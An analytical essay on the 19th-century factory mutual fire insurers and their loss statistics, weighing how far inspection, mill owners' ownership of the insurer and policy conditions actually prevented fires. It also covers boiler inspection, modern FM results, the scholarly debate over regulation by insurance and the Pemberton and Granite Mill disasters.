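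On these figures, the Boston company's mills lost between a third and a half as much per $100 as insured property in general, even though a Boston insurance president had once been willing to bet that mills like these would burn. Atkinson had already written in 1883 that insuring a mill with the mutuals cost much less than the average premium on the best-built churches, schools and hospitals.

The net cost of insurance is a poor measure of safety. Mutuals and stock insurers covered the largest mills together. The mutual coverage cost the owner less because it paid a dividend, although the building and its chance of fire were the same. An owner could therefore save a great deal by joining a mutual even if his mill became no safer.

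### What a fifty-year average can hide

The 16.5-cent loss rate mostly reflects the years after Atkinson's reforms. Total losses of $4.02 million at that rate imply that the Boston company wrote about $2.44 billion of insurance in fifty years. If its business grew steadily between the few years for which Atkinson gives figures, it wrote only about $450 million of this by the end of 1878 and the remaining four-fifths or more after that.

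The company's early loss rate is uncertain. In its 1879 comparison of its ten classes, the best class lost 10 per cent of premiums and the worst about 60 per cent, so the rate for the whole company must lie between the two. The later losses in the table are those needed to produce the fifty-year average if premiums in the early period averaged 90 cents per $100.

| Share of premiums lost to fire up to 1878 | Losses per $100 up to 1878 | Implied losses per $100, 1879–1900 |
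|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18 cents | 16 cents |
| 40% | 36 cents | 12 cents |
| 60% | 54 cents | 8 cents |

Losses may have hardly changed, or they may have fallen by more than four-fifths. The middle case, a fall of two-thirds, is plausible, but Atkinson's totals don't make it more likely than the other two.

Even a full table by decade would have been hard to read, because a few fires did most of the damage.

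| Boston company's loss in one fire | Fires, 1850–1900 | Total loss | Share of all losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 or more | 4 | $567,925 | 14% |
| $50,000–$100,000 | 12 | $812,276 | 20% |
| $20,000–$50,000 | 37 | $1,114,796 | 28% |
| $5,000–$20,000 | 77 | $794,517 | 20% |
| Under $5,000 | 1,797 | $735,235 | 18% |

Fewer than 3 per cent of the fires caused more than 60 per cent of the losses. If fires of these sizes had struck independently, and neither the mills nor the amount of insurance had changed, chance alone would typically have moved a decade's losses up or down by about a quarter. A 20 per cent fall from one decade to the next would therefore be weak evidence that the mills had become safer. Losses would have to halve before chance became an unlikely explanation, and even then it would not be ruled out. Atkinson says that losses varied greatly from year to year before 1878.

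Atkinson's accounts contain a mistake that affects the last line of the table. He gives the total for fires under $5,000 as $206,975, which is $528,000 too little to make up his overall total. The table instead uses his overall total minus the amount for larger fires. If the $206,975 is right and the overall total is wrong, the fifty-year average falls from 16.5 cents to 14.3. The general picture is the same either way, and Atkinson used the total that made his company look worse.

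### Other reasons for low losses

The mutuals chose their members for being safe, and this alone would have given them lower losses than other insurers. Dropping dangerous mills had a similar effect over time. Suppose a company insures 100 mills of equal value. Eighty of them lose an average of 20 cents a year per $100 insured, and the other 20 lose 80 cents, so the company's average is 32 cents. If it stops insuring the 20 dangerous mills, its average drops by more than a third, to 20 cents, even though no mill has become safer. The dangerous mills still have fires, but their owners or other insurers now bear the losses.

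Atkinson cancelled mills' policies on a large scale in 1878 and 1879, so a comparison of the Boston company's losses before and after his reforms would mix the effect of some mills improving with the effect of others leaving. He neither followed the cancelled mills after they left nor reported losses only for mills that were members throughout, so his figures can't separate the two effects.

A subtler problem is regression to the mean. The mills or classes with the worst records will usually do better afterwards even if nobody changes anything, because part of their bad record was bad luck. The mutuals investigated whatever had recently cost them most, so some of the improvement that followed would have come anyway.

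Mills were also becoming safer for reasons that had little to do with insurance, such as larger city water mains and the replacement of open flames by electric light. National losses are only a weak check on how much these changes achieved. According to Hopkins and Bond, American fire losses rose from $109 million in 1890 to $166 million in 1901, and the insured part rose from $65 million to $101 million. But the amount of property was also growing, so losses per $100 of property may still have fallen.

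Differences in how fully owners insured also bias the comparison with other insured property. Most fires destroy only part of a building. If a fire does $10,000 of damage to a mill worth $100,000, an insurer with a $50,000 policy may lose $20 per $100 insured, while one with a $100,000 policy loses $10. The mutuals tried to cover mills in full, while Atkinson describes most American fire insurance as partial. Some of the gap between 16.5 cents and the national figure may therefore reflect fuller coverage of the mills rather than smaller fires.

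The mutuals' officers compiled nearly all of these numbers. Zartman reprinted many of them in 1909, but his chapter on the factory mutuals abridges Atkinson's own text, so it does not independently confirm them. State regulators outside Massachusetts and Rhode Island often had no authority over the companies, which signed their contracts in Boston and Providence. Maine's *Insurance Commissioner's Report* (1914) notes that many mutuals insuring mills had only just entered the state's system, after a change in its rules and taxes. Earlier official figures for Maine would therefore have missed much of their business.

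But Atkinson could not have made up a good record entirely, because members knew what dividends they received and whether they had ever paid an assessment. A company with heavy losses could not have gone fifty years without an assessment unless it charged very high premiums, which members could have compared with those of stock insurers. It is therefore credible that losses were low, though this does not show why.

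The money figures also omit some damage. The Boston company's only legal dispute over a claim concerned the Pemberton Mill, which collapsed because of a faulty cast-iron post and then caught fire. As far as Atkinson could learn, the company paid only what the property was worth after the collapse and before the fire. Its fire losses therefore leave out the damage from the collapse, which no fire precaution would have prevented.

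### Comparisons within one kind of mill

Comparing the same kind of mill before and after a new standard avoids some of these problems, because the mix of properties changes less. Paper mills are the best example, because most owners rebuilt and stayed insured. The Boston company then went ten years without a paper mill loss of more than $5,000.

How surprising this was depends on how many paper mills the company insured, which Atkinson does not say. Over fifty years the company had 130 fires costing it $5,000 or more, about 26 per decade. The table gives the chance that paper mills would by luck have gone ten years without such a fire.

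| Paper mills' share of the company's insurance | If they were as risky as the average property | If they were twice as risky |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 27% | 7% |
| 10% | 7% | 0.6% |

Since paper mills had been much riskier than average, luck is unlikely to explain the ten clear years unless the Boston company insured very few of them. But if the new Paper Mill Mutual took over part of the insurance on each mill, a fire of the same size would have cost the Boston company less, and more of its losses would have stayed below $5,000. Sprinklers were also becoming more common in those years. The paper mills probably became safer, but we can't tell from the ten clear years how much of the improvement came from the new roofs and layouts.

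The evidence that the Boston company's kerosene rules reduced losses is much stronger for lanterns than for fixed lamps. At one time the company insured at least 150 properties lit by kerosene lamps. It had owners replace unsuitable lamps, checked the quality of the oil, and banned a cheap and dangerous type of lantern. Afterwards it had only one kerosene loss of more than $1,000, from a bad lantern that a workman had brought in from outside. Lanterns had caused many fires before the ban, but Atkinson says kerosene had never caused a considerable loss except through bad lanterns, so the new rules for fixed lamps had almost nothing to improve on.

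These comparisons support the view that the mutuals prevented fires, since losses from particular causes fell after the companies dealt with those causes. But the comparisons cannot be added up into a figure for the whole system. Atkinson himself wrote that "no one distrusts statistics more than one who has compiled as many figures" as he had.

### The tenth of 1 per cent

Atkinson expected that fully protected mills would in future lose an average of ten cents or less per $100 insured (0.1 per cent). He started with the 16.5 cents and subtracted about 2.5 for the five fires that had badly damaged a second property, and at least 4 more for other large fires of the previous twenty years that he judged sprinklers would have stopped.

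This method is weak because it removes the disasters Atkinson had learned to prevent without adding any new ones. A forecast made the same way before the engine fire would have left that fire out. Atkinson allowed for "an occasional failure of all safeguards" but did not include a cost for it.

The Salem fire of 1914 gives some idea of that cost. At the ten cents per $100 that Atkinson forecast, the mutuals would have lost about $1 million a year on the $1 billion they insured in 1900. Smith put their Salem loss at about $3 million, or three years of losses at that rate. Spread over the years from 1901 to 1914, it comes to about 2 cents per $100, or less if the companies' business kept growing. For Atkinson to be right, all other fires could have cost no more than about 8 cents per $100. That was possible for mills with sprinklers throughout, but his forecast remains unproven.

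### FM's losses today

FM still sends engineers to the properties it insures. According to FM's *Site evaluations*, the engineers assess a site's construction, use, protection and exposure to outside hazards, and how its managers deal with danger. The owner then receives a report and works with a consultant on a plan to prevent losses. But FM now also covers storms, floods and machinery breakdowns around the world, so its results can't be compared with those of an insurer of New England mills.

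FM (2026) described its own losses in 2025 as "historically low" and credited its clients, who had completed more than 48,000 of its recommendations. It also announced a membership credit of about $1.5 billion, the modern form of the dividend, which takes 10 to 20 per cent off a renewal premium depending on how long the client has been a member. With a separate credit for making sites more resilient, policyholders were due to receive $2.3 billion, about a fifth of the $11.5 billion of yearly premiums that FM had in force at the end of 2025.

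FM's *Progress Through Partnership* (2026) gives a combined ratio of 72.4 per cent for the year. This ratio is an insurer's losses and expenses as a share of its premiums, so anything under 100 per cent means a profit on insurance. FM's figure includes its credits to policyholders and would have been lower without them.

A single good year is weak evidence about prevention, as FM's results from a few years earlier show. The table gives losses, excluding expenses, as a share of premiums.

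| Year | All losses | Natural disasters | Mainly fire, explosion and breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 100.8% | Not given | Not given |
| 2018 | 100.1% | 43.7% | 52.5% |
| 2019 | 52.5% | 8.4% | 42.3% |

These figures come from FM Global's *annual report 2018* and FM's *annual report 2019*. Losses almost halved in one year, and about three-quarters of the fall came from natural disasters. FM's engineers cannot have changed its clients' buildings enough in twelve months to explain this. The 2019 report attributes the fall to a fairly quiet year for natural hazards and to earlier disasters that cost less than FM had set aside for them. Such ratios also fall when an insurer raises its prices, even if the amount of fire and flood damage stays the same.

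FM also estimates that its clients reduced their "loss expectancies" by $988 billion in 2025, an average of about $20 million for each completed recommendation. This figure must be closer to a sum of what clients could lose in many possible disasters, most of which will not happen in any given year. At 86 times FM's yearly premiums, it is too large to be the actual damage avoided in a year. The estimate may help FM decide which work matters most, but it is a calculation by FM's engineers, not a count of losses.

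### The Katrina comparison

FM's best-known evidence comes from Hurricane Katrina in 2005. Shivan Subramaniam, then FM's chief executive, said in an interview that the company had reviewed its clients' sites after the storm, and that those that had followed its engineers' recommendations had suffered "eight times less damage" than those that had not (Dankwa, 2006, in *RIMS*). He added that FM's combined ratio for 2005 was around 70 per cent, despite Katrina and the company's large share of the market.

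Owners had decided for themselves whether to follow the advice, so the two groups of sites probably differed in other ways. An owner with a sound building might need only a few cheap repairs and do them at once, while one with a weak roof might face a large bill and put the work off. Owners who followed the advice may also have had more money, better maintenance or sites further from the coast.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose the storm hits 100 strong buildings, which would each suffer $100,000 of damage without improvements, and 100 weak ones, which would each suffer $700,000. Following the advice halves the damage to either kind. The owners of 90 strong buildings and 10 weak ones follow it. Average damage is then $80,000 among the buildings whose owners followed the advice and $640,000 among the rest. That is an eightfold difference, although the advice only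 halved the damage at each site.

The true effect could be larger or smaller than in this example. In its annual reports for 2018 and 2019, FM also says that clients who followed its recommendations fared better than those who did not, so the pattern was not limited to one storm. But these reports make the same comparison, and the same differences between owners could produce the pattern each time. Even so, much of the advice probably works, because fastening down a roof, for example, makes it harder for wind to lift.

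A fairer test would compare sites with similar buildings in similar winds. Better still, FM could compare owners who had finished the recommended work before the storm with owners who had agreed to it but whose contractors had not yet started. The Boston company's engine fire offered one such case, because it happened before the mill's sprinklers were finished. A large hurricane might hit dozens of sites where the agreed work was still unfinished.

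## Which features of the system produced the prevention

The factory mutuals were owned by their members, who shared losses. They also selected which factories to insure, inspected them, did research and set conditions for cover. Some of these features did more than others to prevent fires, and sharing losses on its own would have made owners less careful.

### One hundred mills and a $500 device

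In a hypothetical group of 100 equal mills, a fire-protection device costs $500 a year per mill and reduces a mill's expected loss (its average loss over many years) by $1,500 a year. An uninsured owner who buys one gains $1,000 a year on average.

Now suppose the 100 owners share all fire losses equally and set no conditions. An owner who buys the device still pays the full $500, but the $1,500 saving is split among all the owners, so he gets only $15 of it. He would be $485 worse off, so he does not buy it. The same is true for every other owner, so nobody buys the device and the group misses a gain of $100,000 a year. If the pool requires everyone to buy it, each member pays $500 for the device and $1,500 less towards losses.

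| Arrangement | Yearly result for an owner who buys the device |
|---|---|
| No insurance | Gains $1,000 |
| Full cover from a stock insurer at a fixed premium | Loses $500 |
| Pool of 100 mills without conditions | Loses $485 |
| Pool of three mills without conditions | Breaks even |
| Pool of 100 mills that cuts his premium by $1,500 | Gains $1,000 |
| Pool of 100 mills in which everyone must buy | Gains $1,000 |

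Without conditions or discounts, a mutual with many members gives an owner hardly more reason to take care than a stock insurer does. The incentive is stronger in very small pools. With three members, the owner's share of the saving is $500, which just covers the cost.

The economists Barigozzi, Bourlès and colleagues (2011), in *Risk-sharing with self-insurance*, worked out a general version of this problem. In their model, *n* identical people can each make an effort *e* that reduces the size of a loss *L(e)*, as a sprinkler does. Each person suffers a loss with probability *p*. If the pool pays losses in full and its members decide separately, a member counts only one *n*th of the reduction in his own loss. Leaving out the model's adjustment for people's dislike of risk, he stops where

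−*pL′(e)*/*n* = *C′(e)*.

Here −*L′(e)* is how much a little more effort would reduce the loss, and *C′(e)* is what the extra effort would cost him. If the members choose a common level of effort together, the *n* disappears and they take as much care as is worthwhile. With full cover at a fixed premium from a stock insurer, the left side is zero, so the customer makes no effort.

A stock insurer can restore some of an owner's effort to prevent fires by paying only part of each loss. In the example, an owner would have to bear about a third of his losses before the device was worth buying. The factory mutuals tried to cover mills in full, so they could not rely on this. Their members had to cooperate on prevention, and Barigozzi and colleagues find that people can sustain such cooperation without outside enforcement only if the pool is small enough. In a small pool, each member has more to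 lose if the others respond to his carelessness by becoming careless themselves.

In the model, an insurer cannot write effort into the contract. This was only partly true of mills, where policy conditions worked better for equipment than for daily conduct. An inspector could see whether a room had sprinklers, and the company could refuse to renew the policy if it didn't. But he could not tell whether an overseer would shut a valve without warning the room below, as happened at the Cocheco mill.

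Some owners would have bought the device without a rule. A fire also stops production, and an owner would break even if the device saved him $485 a year in lost business that his policy did not cover. This may partly explain why Kilburn and Borden installed sprinklers before the mutuals required them. Falling prices and good results must have persuaded some others later, but given the arithmetic, many would probably have waited if the companies had let them.

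### Why manufacturers owned the insurer

A stock insurer could have set the same conditions, so mutual ownership needs a separate explanation. The legal scholar Henry Hansmann offered several explanations in 1985, and they fit different parts of the mill record.

Mill owners may have prevented fires in 1835 because they could judge one another's mills better than an outside insurer could. Allen and his associates knew the other policyholders then. This explanation fits later years less well. By the end of 1851 the Boston company had 110 members and relied on its officers' memories instead of members knowing one another. When Atkinson compared lubricating oils, the owners found that they understood neither their own costs nor their competitors'. After 1878 the companies relied on paid inspectors, whom a stock insurer could also have hired.

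Another explanation is that stock insurers charged safe mills too much because they set one rate for a whole class. Allen's failure to get a discount fits this explanation well. Overcharging explains why a careful owner would leave a stock insurer, but he could save money by leaving without making his mill any safer. The mutuals also had a version of this problem until 1879, when the Boston company began to check its rates against its losses.

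Safe owners who want to avoid paying for others' losses also have a reason to keep their pool small. Barigozzi and colleagues describe a model by Ligon and Thistle in which low-risk people form small mutuals and high-risk people form large ones. High-risk people stay out of the small mutuals because small mutuals spread losses less well, and high-risk people value that spreading more. Allen's first company, which would insure a mill for no more than $15,000, looks like one of the small mutuals. The model's large mutuals fit the history less well, because the mills Allen's company rejected presumably went to stock insurers rather than forming a large mutual of their own.

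Hansmann also pointed out that a stock insurer could pay to inspect a mill and then lose the customer. Suppose a survey costs $500 and leads to repairs that cut the expected loss by $200 a year. An insurer that covers the whole mill at an unchanged premium recovers its money in two and a half years. If a rival sees the improved mill and wins the customer with a lower premium after one year, the first insurer loses $300.

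Splitting a building's cover among many insurers made this worse. An insurer with one-twentieth of the cover would gain $10 a year from the survey and need 50 years to recover the cost, although the twenty insurers together would gain $200 a year. Each insurer is in the same position as an owner in the pool of 100 mills. The factory mutuals also shared large mills, but they paid for inspections jointly. Stock insurers did something similar through their local boards, which, as Baranoff explains, let them collect and analyse data on a scale that none could afford alone. Both groups solved the problem by cooperating, which did not depend on who owned the insurers.

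Mutual ownership mattered more for research. If a study costs $10,000 and saves each mill $300 a year, one owner paying alone would need 33 years to recover the money, but 100 owners sharing the cost would recover it in four months. A large stock insurer could have spread the cost just as widely, but its investors would have gained directly only from smaller claims. The mutuals' research often had other benefits for the mills, such as cheaper lubrication. Because the mill owners also owned the mutual, they received these benefits as well as the savings on claims, and so had reason to pay for studies that would not have been worthwhile for fire prevention alone.

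The members' similar interests also helped. Most early members ran textile mills, so a safe lantern or a good floor design was useful to nearly all of them. Even so, the companies disagreed over conflagration and sprinklers.

### Shared uncertainty and scarce capital

A mutual can be useful even if it prevents no fires, when nobody knows how dangerous an industry is becoming. In *A Theory of Mutual Formation and Moral Hazard*, Smith and Stutzer (1995) argue from the history of insurance that mutuals arose as an efficient response to both moral hazard and aggregate uncertainty, which affects all policyholders at once.

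Suppose new machinery will bring the average fire loss to either $200 or $600 a year per mill, with equal probability. A mutual can collect $1,000 from each member and, leaving aside expenses, return $800 or $400 when the result is known. A stock insurer that charges a fixed $400 breaks even on average but loses $200 per mill if the machinery proves dangerous. Insuring more mills does not reduce this risk, because the machinery affects them all. The insurer needs capital to cover the possible loss, and its investors want payment for risking their money, so it has to charge more than $400.

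New England's mill owners faced uncertain fire losses in the 1870s, when mills were getting larger and adopting faster machines and mineral oil. Members of a mutual accepted an uncertain dividend instead of paying investors to bear the uncertainty. Smith and Stutzer, as summarized by Barigozzi and colleagues, also argued that such policies can separate safer customers from riskier ones because the two groups choose different contracts.

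This accounts well for the deposits, dividends and assessments but less well for the prevention, because a member of a large pool gets back very little of the money his own care saves the pool. The factory mutuals paid dividends before and after the reforms of 1878, so dividends alone can't explain the reforms.

Capital may also help explain when manufacturers founded their companies. Zanjani, in *Regulation, Capital, and the Evolution of Organizational Form in U.S. Life Insurance*, studied life insurers founded between 1900 and 1949. Of 138 new mutuals, 114 began in places and years where the law required at least $100,000 to start a stock company but no more than $25,000 to start a mutual. Mutuals were unusually popular in the 1930s, when they made up about a third of newly incorporated life insurers. Zanjani suggests people may turn to mutuals in a crisis partly because capital is expensive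 and mutuals need less of it.

Life insurance is a different business, but the same explanation could apply to the six factory mutuals founded in the five years after the Chicago and Boston fires. Investors who had just seen 100 insurers go bankrupt were probably reluctant to put money into new ones. If so, the new mutuals are weak evidence that mutual ownership prevents fires, and may show only that manufacturers could still organize insurance when investors were unwilling to fund it.

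### Forty-three years of mutual ownership

The factory mutuals existed for 43 years before they began systematic inspection. Manufacturers owned them throughout that time, so ownership was not enough to produce quarterly inspections, tables of losses by cause, or a rule on sprinklers.

Part of the delay was unavoidable, because Parmelee did not patent his sprinkler until 1874 and no insurer could have required such a device much earlier. But Whiting had been recording the circumstances of fires since the 1850s, and anyone could have counted how many had started with a lantern. Once there were several companies, they could also have arranged to share inspectors.

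The early companies prevented some fires by selecting their members, visiting them once a year, and having them protect dangerous rooms. In a small company this may have been enough, because the members knew one another and a careless owner risked his reputation as well as his policy. As the companies grew, each owner received a smaller share of the savings he produced, and fewer members knew him. This is consistent with Barigozzi and colleagues' finding that cooperation is easier to sustain in a small pool. Formal inspection would then have replaced informal control that no longer worked. But the timing also depended on Atkinson, who changed the Boston company within two years of taking over, while its ownership stayed the same.

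Owning the insurer did not make members see its inspectors as allies. In the chapter that Zartman reprints, Atkinson says that the most difficult part of a mutual president's work is overcoming owners' antagonism towards underwriters. The owners he described also owned the company that the underwriters worked for. A member may have known that he was a part-owner but still felt the cost of a new pump much more than his small share of the benefit.

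Ownership probably made the new rules easier to accept. Suppose a stock insurer orders 100 customers to buy a $500 device without lowering their premiums. Each customer loses $500, and the insurer gains $150,000. The customers will object until the insurer shares the gain or a competitor offers them a better price. In a mutual, customers get the saving back in their next dividend, so Atkinson could insist on sprinklers without anyone suspecting that the money would go to investors.

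### An insurer of boilers

Boiler explosions, another danger in the same mills, provide the best test of whether prevention required mutual ownership. The main American boiler insurer, the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, belonged to investors. It opened in 1866, twelve years before Atkinson's reforms.

Fitch's *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, written for the industry's fiftieth anniversary in the United States, traces the idea of inspecting boilers to a public meeting in England after a disastrous explosion in 1854. The next year, steam users in Manchester formed an association that inspected boilers but did not insure them. In 1859 another English company began to offer insurance along with inspections. Boiler owners had therefore been willing to pay for inspection alone. With insurance, the inspectors' employer lost money if they missed a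 defect.

In Zartman's collection, one of the Hartford company's own people describes its methods. Before the company issued a policy, an inspector crawled through the boiler if it was large enough, measured it, and answered as many as 75 questions about it. If it was too small to enter, he filled it with water and pumped in a little more to see whether it leaked or bulged under pressure. He received the same pay whether he accepted or rejected the boiler. A chief inspector then calculated the pressure it could safely carry, and sometimes found a weakness that the first inspector had missed.

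The company would not insure a boiler it considered unsafe, whatever the owner was willing to pay. It was stricter than the factory mutuals, which insured dangerous paper mills at a higher price while their owners rebuilt them. A boiler's condition hardly affected the price of insurance, because the company charged a standard rate of 1 per cent of the sum insured for three years.

After issuing the policy, the company usually inspected the boiler four times a year. It announced the full internal inspection in advance, since the boiler had to be cold and empty, but made the other visits without warning. On one unannounced visit to a Massachusetts cotton mill, the inspector found nobody in the boiler room and heard steam escaping. Part of the brickwork had fallen, and the fire was heating an end of the boiler that had no water behind it. He was putting out the fire when the attendant came back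 and demanded to know why he was interfering. According to the company's account, the boiler would probably have exploded within minutes.

Fitch reports that inspection took about half of boiler insurers' premiums. A $5,000 policy on a single boiler brought in $50 for three years, or $16.67 a year, which would have left about $2 for each of the four annual visits. Fitch warned that insurers who tried to save on inspection risked increasing their losses by much more than they saved.

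| Hartford company, 1908 | |
|---|---|
| Inspectors | More than 200 |
| Complete inspections | 124,990 |
| Defects found | 151,359 |
| Defects considered dangerous | 15,878 |
| Boilers condemned | 572 |

The inspectors found about one dangerous defect for every eight complete inspections, so they were looking hard. That rate doesn't show how many explosions they prevented, because many of the defects would not have caused an explosion that year. Inspection failed to prevent some disasters. In 1905 an explosion and fire at Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people, and Fitch calls it one of the worst calamities in the history of boiler insurance.

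An inspector could not force an owner to make repairs, but the company could cancel his policy. If the boiler then exploded, the owner would have no insurance and might face heavy lawsuits for ignoring the warning. These policies also covered harm to others, including deaths, injuries and damage to neighbours' property. The risk of lawsuits therefore gave the company leverage that it seldom gave the factory mutuals, which mainly covered the owner's own mill.

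The Hartford company had no American competitor until 1883, so at first it could pay for inspections without worrying about losing the customers afterward. Hansmann's explanation may therefore be right about ordinary fire insurers, who competed hard, even though a stock insurer succeeded with boilers. But the Hartford company kept inspecting after competitors arrived. By about 1916, thirteen companies insured boilers in the United States, and inspection still took half of the premiums. One reason may be that boilers wear out and need frequent inspections, which an owner would lose by leaving the company.

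Stock fire insurers also followed the factory mutuals. In 1890 a group of them formed the Factory Insurance Association to jointly inspect and insure well-protected factories. Atkinson, who competed with them, wrote in 1900 that stock companies had "of late, with excellent results" begun to instruct owners and to refuse those who neglected their duty. By 1909 the Hartford Fire Insurance Company had a department for well-protected factories. Its superintendent explains in Zartman's collection that an owner could get a plan for sprinklers and learn his future premium before deciding whether to install them.

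Mutual ownership was therefore not necessary for inspection or for setting conditions, but it may have mattered more for which insurers acted first. The mutuals took up automatic sprinklers while stock fire insurers were still doing little about them. Once the best mills could get cheaper insurance from a mutual, stock insurers had to offer something similar or lose those mills as customers.

### The dispute over regulation by insurance

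Scholars disagree about how often insurers improve safety. *Outsourcing regulation*, a 2012 article by Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue, argues that private insurers can replace or add to government safety regulation, and sometimes do it better. Insurers have detailed information about losses and compete for customers by finding cheap ways to reduce them. Their tools include varying the premium, refusing cover, advising customers, writing safety codes and paying for research, all of which the factory mutuals used.

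In a shorter version for the Cato Institute, the two scholars write that insurers developed many of the fire-prevention standards that builders, courts and lawmakers later accepted. They also describe home insurers' discounts for smoke detectors and sprinklers. Their example of a car-tracking device resembles the 100-mill problem. Because thieves can't tell which cars have the device, each one also protects other people's cars, so owners buy too few. An insurer that covers many cars gains from this wider protection and can pass on some of the gain as a discount.

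Ben-Shahar and Logue prefer such discounts to fixed rules because each customer can decide whether a precaution is worth its cost to him. Suppose one of the 100 mills has an awkward layout, so the device would cost $2,000 a year there and still save only $1,500. The owner could sensibly decline it if he were offered a discount, but under a fixed rule he would have to buy it at a net loss of $500 a year.

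But a discount only works if it is large enough. If the pool in the example underestimates how much the device reduces losses and offers only $400 off the premium, no owner will install the device. The Boston company could easily have misjudged the right discount, because most of its classes were too small to give reliable loss figures. To justify requiring sprinklers, it only had to know that they were worth more than they cost in nearly every mill. The requirement also protected the other members from an owner who misjudged his own risk.

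The best-measured example in the article is underground fuel tanks. Ben-Shahar and Logue report that accidents fell by more than 20 per cent when a change in the law moved tank owners from government clean-up funds to private insurers, who set each owner's premium according to risk. The study they cite estimated that in Michigan alone the change prevented 3,000 leaks over eight years and saved $400 million in clean-up costs. The result supports the view that the terms of cover matter, as they do in the pool of 100 mills. But the government funds were also a form of cover, so the study does not show whether insured owners are more careful than uninsured ones.

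The central dispute is whether insurance leaves less harm than there would have been without it, despite moral hazard. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work*, calls such a reduction a net regulatory effect. Trout, who works for an AI underwriting company and applies the idea to AI developers, names Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz among the sceptics. Trout cites their 2022 article for cases in which insurers charged too little to win customers, failed to work together, or encouraged customers to tick boxes and hide information.

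Sceptics also object that an insurer may only be restoring an incentive for prevention that insurance itself removed. In the 100-mill example, an uninsured owner gains $1,000 by buying the device. The pool removes his reason to buy it, and the rule restores that reason. The rule therefore greatly increases prevention compared with a pool that has no conditions, but does not increase it compared with having no insurance.

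The factory mutuals could do better than that only if uninsured owners would have taken too little care. Ignorance is one likely reason they would have. If an owner thinks the device will save him $300 a year when it will save $1,500, he won't buy it even without insurance. A mutual that has studied hundreds of fires can correct him. Before the Boston company studied lanterns and lubricating oils, an uninsured owner would have had little idea how to prevent the fires they caused, however much he wanted to.

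Trout distinguishes the benefit of expert advice from a net regulatory effect. An owner may buy insurance partly for the inspector's knowledge, much as the steam users of Manchester paid for inspections that came without insurance. By this distinction, some of what the mutuals achieved, such as persuading owners to hang heating pipes near the ceiling, was a useful service to willing customers. Making a reluctant owner install sprinklers is closer to regulation.

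Picker rooms are the closest thing to a direct comparison with uninsured property. While the mutuals refused to insure these rooms because they were too dangerous, the owners probably carried the whole risk and so had a strong financial reason to protect them. If Atkinson's calculation about picker buildings was right, the most dangerous room in the mill became safer than the rest after its owner had passed most of the risk to others. Some of that improvement may have come from better equipment that uninsured owners would eventually have bought too.

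## Whom the system left unprotected

A factory mutual paid for first-party losses, meaning fire damage to its members' own buildings, machinery and stock. It did not pay for third-party losses, meaning harm to others for which the insured may be legally liable, which is a large part of the worry about AI developers. A worker's death in a mill fire therefore cost the other members nothing. It usually cost the owner little too, because employers then had very little legal liability to their workers. Members shared a financial interest in saving mills, and workers benefited only when the same precautions also protected them.

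### The Pemberton Mill

At about a quarter to five on 10 January 1860, the Pemberton Mill in Lawrence, Massachusetts, collapsed with some 600 people inside. Rescuers were still digging late that evening when a lantern broke and set the wreckage on fire. John J. Dyer & Co.'s *An Authentic History of the Lawrence Calamity*, published the same year, gives the death toll as nearly a hundred. Later estimates, many of them collected in US Deadly Events' *1860 — Jan 10, building collapse and fire, Pemberton Cotton Mills, Lawrence, MA*, range from 88 to 145.

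Thirty insurers had covered the property for a total of $415,000. Four were factory mutuals, which together covered $92,500, and the Boston Manufacturers Mutual had the largest single policy, for $40,000. The mill must have looked like a good fire risk, with heavy plank floors, perforated pipes and hose in every room, and five force pumps, but the collapse disabled its water system.

In its verdict, printed in the Boston Evening Transcript's *The Lawrence Catastrophe*, the coroner's jury blamed the iron supports under the floors and called the cast-iron pillars "outrageously defective". The lowest pillars should have been five-eighths of an inch thick, but some pillars were only an eighth of an inch thick on one side. The short iron pieces that joined the pillars were too weak even when properly cast. The lowest of these pieces carried at least 25 tons each and would break at about 45, while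 a sound pillar could hold 190. The jurors held the foundry's foreman and the supervising engineer responsible, but believed the owners had never had reason to distrust the building.

The insurers disputed the claim. Atkinson writes that they questioned whether the collapse, through the owner's neglect, had changed the risk in a way the policies did not cover. The case apparently went to arbitration, and the insurers compromised by paying for the wreck as it stood before the fire. That sum depended on the value of the wrecked machinery and cloth, not on the number of people trapped underneath. The injured and bereaved relied on a public relief fund. Atkinson treats the disaster as a dispute over a claim and links no new safety rule to it.

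### The Granite Mill

On 19 September 1874 a bearing overheated in a spinning mule on the fourth floor of the Granite Mill in Fall River, Massachusetts. Ellen Jones, who worked on the top floor, later sued the company, and the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Jones v. Mills* records what she offered to prove. The flame was at first about the size of a candle's. A man ran for the hose but got no water from it. By the time he threw a vessel of water on the fire, it had grown too large to put out, and nobody had yet raised the alarm.

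The mill's only staircase was in a tower, which soon filled with smoke. Fire escapes on both sides of the tower stopped at the fifth story, one floor below the attic where Jones worked. A newspaper correspondent wrote that 44 girls and seven men worked in the attic, and that a firemen's ladder ended about ten feet below its windows (*Terrible Fire at Fall River in America*, Papers Past). Jones climbed down a length of yarn as far as she could and dropped the rest of the way.

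The fire killed 23 people, most of them children, and injured 36. Michigan Tech's *Granite Mills* gives 30 deaths, and the correspondent's early estimate of 40 was too high. A coroner's jury found that the mill's tanks, pumps, pipes and hoses lacked water that morning. People could hear the alarm only on the floor where it sounded. The jurors thought that an earlier warning would have saved many people on the top floor, and that enough fire escapes there would have prevented the deaths.

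None of these accounts names the mill's insurers. Fall River had had its own factory mutual since 1870, but the Granite Mill may not have been a member. There is also no sign that the fire changed the mutuals' rules. Atkinson does not mention workers' deaths among his reasons for the 1878 reforms.

The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court rejected Jones's claim in *Jones v. Granite Mills* in December 1878. Justice Endicott reasoned that the company had done its duty by supplying hose and tanks, so the lack of water must have been the fault of the employees who looked after them. Under the fellow-servant rule, a worker could not recover damages from an employer for another employee's negligence. The court explained in *Holden v. Fitchburg R.R.* (1880) that the rule applied even if the two worked in different departments.

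Endicott also held that, unless a statute required it, an employer had no duty to provide a way out of a fire he had not caused. In *Keith v. Granite Mills*, which the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court decided the same day, he ruled that employers had no duty to warn workers of a fire either. The coroner's jury had thought that more exits and an earlier warning would have saved lives.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a second staircase costs $2,000, and that each year the mill has a 1-in-250 chance of a fire in which the staircase would save 20 lives. The building burns down either way, so the staircase saves the mutual nothing on claims, and after the Jones ruling it saves the owner nothing on damages. He might still build it out of concern for his workers, but neither his insurance nor the law gives him a financial reason to.

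### Saving buildings and saving people

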